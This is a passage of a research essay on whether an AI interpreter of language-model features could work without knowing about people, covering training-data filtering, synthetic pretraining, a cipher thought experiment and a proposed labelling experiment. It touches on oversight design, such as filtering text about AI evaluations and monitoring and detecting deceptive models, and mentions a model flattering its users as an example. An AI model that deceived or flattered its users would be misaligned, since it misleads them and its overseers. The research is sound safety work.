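A filter for a hazardous topic has a fairly clear target. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. A genome normally comes with the name of its species, so a program can find the ones to exclude.

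Text about people has no such label and is nearly everywhere. A list of terms like "want", "believe" and "said" would flag almost every novel and newspaper, and many physics papers. Removing all those documents would leave mostly equations, code and tables, from which a model could hardly learn fluent English. Hiding individual words would keep more of the text. For example, "The engineer hoped the bridge would hold" might become three placeholders followed by "the bridge would hold". But the placeholders' positions would still reveal something about where people appear in sentences and what they talk about.

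A language model can learn from even a small amount of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 text. Despite a filter for anachronisms, the model learned about Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. It is easier to check a passage's date than to check whether it reveals something about human motives.

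A model can also infer a fact that no single document contains. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones, and the model could then identify the city as Paris. But it already knew about Paris and only had to connect the distances to that knowledge. An interpreter that had never encountered regret would have no existing concept to connect hints about it to, though it might still form an unnamed concept from them.

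O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise scientific facts from a model because those facts come from a small share of the training documents. Filtering toxic text has been less reliable at preventing harmful behaviour, and they suspect this is because such behaviour does not depend on precise knowledge.

By that reasoning, research knowledge should be the easiest of the four kinds of human knowledge to remove, since interpretability papers are few and have a distinctive vocabulary. Rathi and Radford propose something close to this: filtering out text about AI evaluations and monitoring. A single concept such as a court of appeal might also be removable. Psychological knowledge would be much harder to remove, because almost any story shows people wanting things and hiding things from each other. No one appears to have removed human psychology as a whole from a training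 corpus.

Building such a corpus would require an interpreter that already models people. To identify medical tokens, Rathi and Radford started with sparse autoencoder features. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the features, Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the medical ones, and the researchers used about 600 of them to train a low-compute classifier. The model trained on the filtered corpus would never receive the labels, so using this kind of interpreter would not defeat the purpose of filtering out text about people. But if the labeller missed any human-related features, some of that text could remain in the corpus.

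### Training on data that nobody wrote

Developers could avoid filtering by generating the training data with a program. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual environment would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Recent experiments with language models use long strings of symbols, which are simpler than a virtual environment.

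One kind of string consists of brackets of many types, in which every opening bracket must eventually close. To predict the next symbol, a model has to keep track of which brackets are still open. Another kind comes from cellular automata. A program fills a grid with random values and repeatedly applies a rule f that computes each cell's next value from its neighbours:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ)

where xₜ is the whole grid at step t. In a *neural* cellular automaton, f is a small neural network with random weights. The program writes the successive grids out as a sequence, and the language model learns to predict it. To do this well, the model has to work out what an unseen network computes from examples of its behaviour, which is not so different from an interpreter's job.

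Researchers have mostly used such data as a warm-up before ordinary training. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that 164 million tokens from cellular automata improved later language modelling by up to 6 per cent. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a warm-up of 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the data let a model match ordinary training with 55 per cent of the natural-language text, or 67 per cent of the code.

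Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, dispute how much a warm-up on synthetic data helps. With total compute held equal, the warm-up never beat spending all of it on natural language, even when they had only 100 million tokens of text and had to repeat them. They reproduced a 5.4 per cent improvement from cellular automata, but it disappeared when they started the network from different random weights. Adding the warm-up on top of ordinary training helped at 50 and 100 million tokens of text but not at 1 billion. The models also forgot what they had learned from the synthetic data once they trained on text.

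Whichever side is right, these models all eventually learn from human writing, so they are not examples of capable systems that lack models of humans. A model that stopped after the warm-up might match brackets or continue a cellular automaton, but it could not read a question or write a label. For the synthetic languages, Stern and colleagues replace the table that represents the symbols with a newly initialized one for English, so only the body of the network carries over.

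In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that training on code alone improved programming but not general reasoning. The gains that people often credit to code were better explained by documents that mix code or mathematics with text. Code and mathematics seem more practical training data for an AI trained only on science and engineering, but a strict filter that removes content about people would have trouble keeping these mixed documents, because someone in them is usually explaining something to a reader.

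### Whether the work teaches the interpreter about people

Even if developers managed to train a capable interpreter that knew little about people, it might not stay ignorant of them. The excerpts that activate a language model's features are human texts, and the model's internals encode human concepts, so the interpreter may learn about people by studying either. It would remain ignorant, however, unless it retained what it learned.

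Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer 1,280 tokens of excerpts per feature. At that rate, an interpreter labelling 100,000 features would read 128 million tokens. Stern and colleagues cite estimates that people may learn language from roughly 50 to 100 million. An interpreter would learn less than this comparison suggests, because Paulo and colleagues took their excerpts from a corpus of only 10 million tokens, so the same passages must recur many times. But labelling the features of a larger model would probably require a more varied corpus.

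Instead of text excerpts, an interpreter could use weights and circuit measurements, or a list of the token numbers that a feature promotes. Those numbers have no meaning without the vocabulary. This reduces the problem with human text but doesn't remove the concepts in the subject model itself.

How much the interpreter would learn from those concepts depends on how complete its explanation is. It would learn almost nothing about people from knowing that feature 20,417 feeds into feature 311. But a complete account of how the subject model chooses its next word would let anyone who followed it predict what people write, so it would be a human model by definition. Most interpretability work falls between these extremes. For example, an interpreter would learn much more about people by explaining how a model flatters its users than by explaining how it closes brackets.

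Retention is easier to control. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, and it loses the contents of its prompt when a session ends. Developers could start a new session for every feature, so that the interpreter would lose whatever it had learned about regret from 40 excerpts before it saw the next set. It might still learn a fair amount within each session. Levine and colleagues' model, trained on text older than digital computers, wrote a few simple Python programs after seeing examples in its prompt. These were all single lines or small changes to the examples, so what a model can learn this way is also limited.

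These measures would weaken the interpreter and still leave some routes open:

- **Stored labels.** To explain a circuit, an interpreter needs to know what its features do, so it would have to consult its earlier labels. A file of 100,000 labels would then serve as a memory, even though the weights had not changed.
- **Further training.** Developers normally improve an explainer by training it on labels that scored well. Each new version would then learn from the human texts behind those labels, and from the judge's preferences. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge when they taught their pre-1931 model to follow instructions, and an earlier, smaller version came out of this training speaking in lists, like a modern chatbot.
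- **The subject model.** An interpreter that can run experiments on a language model can give it any text and observe how it continues. It therefore has access to a human model whenever it works, whatever its own weights contain.

The interpreter might not know how to use that access. It would need to understand enough of the subject's replies to learn from them, and developers could restrict its experiments to fixed prompts they had chosen. This restriction would rule out most of what interpretability agents do when they design their own experiments.

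So the teaching argument is strong for an interpreter that learns continually and explains a whole language model, but fairly weak for one that has fixed weights, explains a single component per session and keeps no notes. The second interpreter would be much less useful for finding out whether a model is deceptive, however, because deception probably involves many components at once.

### The regret feature in cipher

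A thought experiment can separate the patterns in human text from the meaning of its words. Suppose someone replaces each distinct word with its own random symbol. "I wish I had called her" becomes K7 Q2 K7 M4 T9 B3, and "if only we had left earlier" becomes R1 D8 W5 M4 J6 C2. An interpreter that knows mathematics but not the key has to explain feature 20,417, which is active on M4 in both sentences.

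How much it can say depends on whether it has only a few excerpts or has learned from a large amount of ciphered text.

| Question | With 40 ciphered excerpts | After learning from a large ciphered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Which symbol is the feature active on here? | M4 | M4 |
| Which earlier symbols matter? | Q2 and D8, found by swapping symbols | The same, and others used in similar ways |
| Would it be active on "I should never have sold the house", in cipher? | Little basis for an answer | Probably predictable |
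| Which other features does it resemble? | Those active on the same excerpts | Those that play a similar role across the language |
| What would an English speaker call it? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Is it a cause for concern? | Unknown | Unknown, unless someone has marked harmful examples |

With only the excerpts, the interpreter can produce the kind of rules that Friedman and colleagues extracted from attention heads. It could do much better with the large corpus. It might detect that the feature is active in passages where a past action comes before an unwelcome result, although it would represent "unwelcome" only as a group of symbols that tend to occur together. Its description would then give many of the same predictions as the label "expressions of regret".

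An interpreter trained on the ciphered corpus would still know a good deal about people. A language model receives each token as an arbitrary number, not as letters. If every word is one token, a model trained from scratch on the ciphered corpus would be essentially the same network as one trained on the original, with the rows of its vocabulary table in a different order. It could predict what a person would write next, as long as everyone used the cipher. It would lack the connection between its symbols and English, or anything else outside the text.

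That connection may be recoverable. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates between text encoders. Different encoders use different vectors for the same text, and vec2vec has no examples of matching pairs to learn from. It learns an adapter for each encoder, A₁ and A₂, and a shared translator T, so that the same text ends up in nearly the same place:

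T(A₁(u)) ≈ T(A₂(v))

where u and v are the two encoders' vectors for one text. For one pair of encoders, the researchers searched batches of 8,192 texts for the one that matched a translated vector. The correct text came first 99 per cent of the time. Without translation it ranked about 4,169th on average, which is close to chance, and an existing method for matching two sets of vectors never put it first either.

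The relations between texts therefore contain enough information to align two encoders without a dictionary. If the same held for a model trained on ciphered text and one trained on ordinary English, someone could translate the interpreter's description of feature 20,417 into "regret" without knowing the key. Translating it would still require a system trained on English, but that system could be separate from the interpreter.

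vec2vec gives less reason to think that an interpreter without any human knowledge could do this. Both encoders had learned from human text, and the researchers trained and tested the translation on the same collection. An encoder that had read only mathematics might represent nothing that corresponds to regret, and no translation can line up a concept with one that isn't there. So the relational structure helps to name concepts that the interpreter has already formed, and it forms them by learning from text about people.

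### An experiment that could decide the matter

The filtering experiments measured how well models predict text, answer questions and later learn the material that was filtered out. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Rathi and Radford had their models label features. A direct test would give the same labelling task to explainers that differ only in how much they have learned about people.

| Explainer | Training text | What it should lack |
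|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything | Nothing |
| No research | Everything except interpretability papers | Research knowledge |
| No psychology | Also without text about motives, emotions and deception | Most psychological knowledge and some concepts |
| Technical | Only mathematics, code and natural science | Most knowledge of people |
| Control | As much text as the technical model, chosen at random | Nothing in particular |

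All five models would have the same size and training compute, and each would label the same features from the same excerpts. The control is necessary because a model with less varied training data may label everything worse. The researchers would also need judges with the same five levels of knowledge, and every judge would score every explainer's labels. Otherwise a judge's knowledge of people could make up for an explainer's lack of it.

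The comparison that matters is between types of feature. People would first sort the features into groups such as punctuation, code, physical objects, emotions and deception. Let S be the average detection score, the share of excerpts that the judge classifies correctly. The extra cost of not knowing people is then

Δ = (S_control − S_technical on emotions) − (S_control − S_technical on code)

Suppose the control model scores 0.80 on both emotion and code features, while the technical model scores 0.62 on emotions and 0.77 on code. The technical model scores 0.18 lower on emotions and 0.03 lower on code, so Δ is 0.15, and labelling emotions depends on knowledge of people. If the technical model scored 0.65 on both, Δ would be zero, and weaker general ability would explain its lower scores. The technical model might also have an advantage on code because it was trained on more of it, so features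 for physical objects would make a useful second comparison.

Scores for single features are noisy, but the experiment could average over many features. If the difference between two explainers' scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 across features, 200 features in each group would give Δ a standard error of about 0.015.

Two additions would test the other arguments. Researchers could repeat the task with a short definition of each relevant concept in the technical model's prompt. If its scores on emotions recovered, as O'Brien and colleagues' models did when they could read an abstract, developers could keep the knowledge in a reference file they control. Researchers could also let one copy of the technical model learn from its labelling while keeping another copy's weights fixed, then test both on questions about people to measure how much the first copy had learned from the work.

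Training five large models may be too expensive, but *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that could produce two explainers from one training run. The method lets unwanted text change only a reserved set of the model's parameters and trains the rest to work without them. Setting the reserved parameters to zero should then remove the knowledge gained from that text. If the text were about emotions, the same model could label features with and without knowledge of emotions.

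A cheaper pilot study could use existing models. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, partly for interpretability research. Both could label features for hazardous biology and features for unrelated subjects. These base models were not trained to follow instructions, so they would need worked examples in the prompt, and their labels might be poor. Levine and colleagues' model could help with a different question, because its training data included plenty of human text but, apart from leaks, nothing about neural network interpretability. It has therefore learned about regret without being trained on anyone's published labels, except any that leaked.
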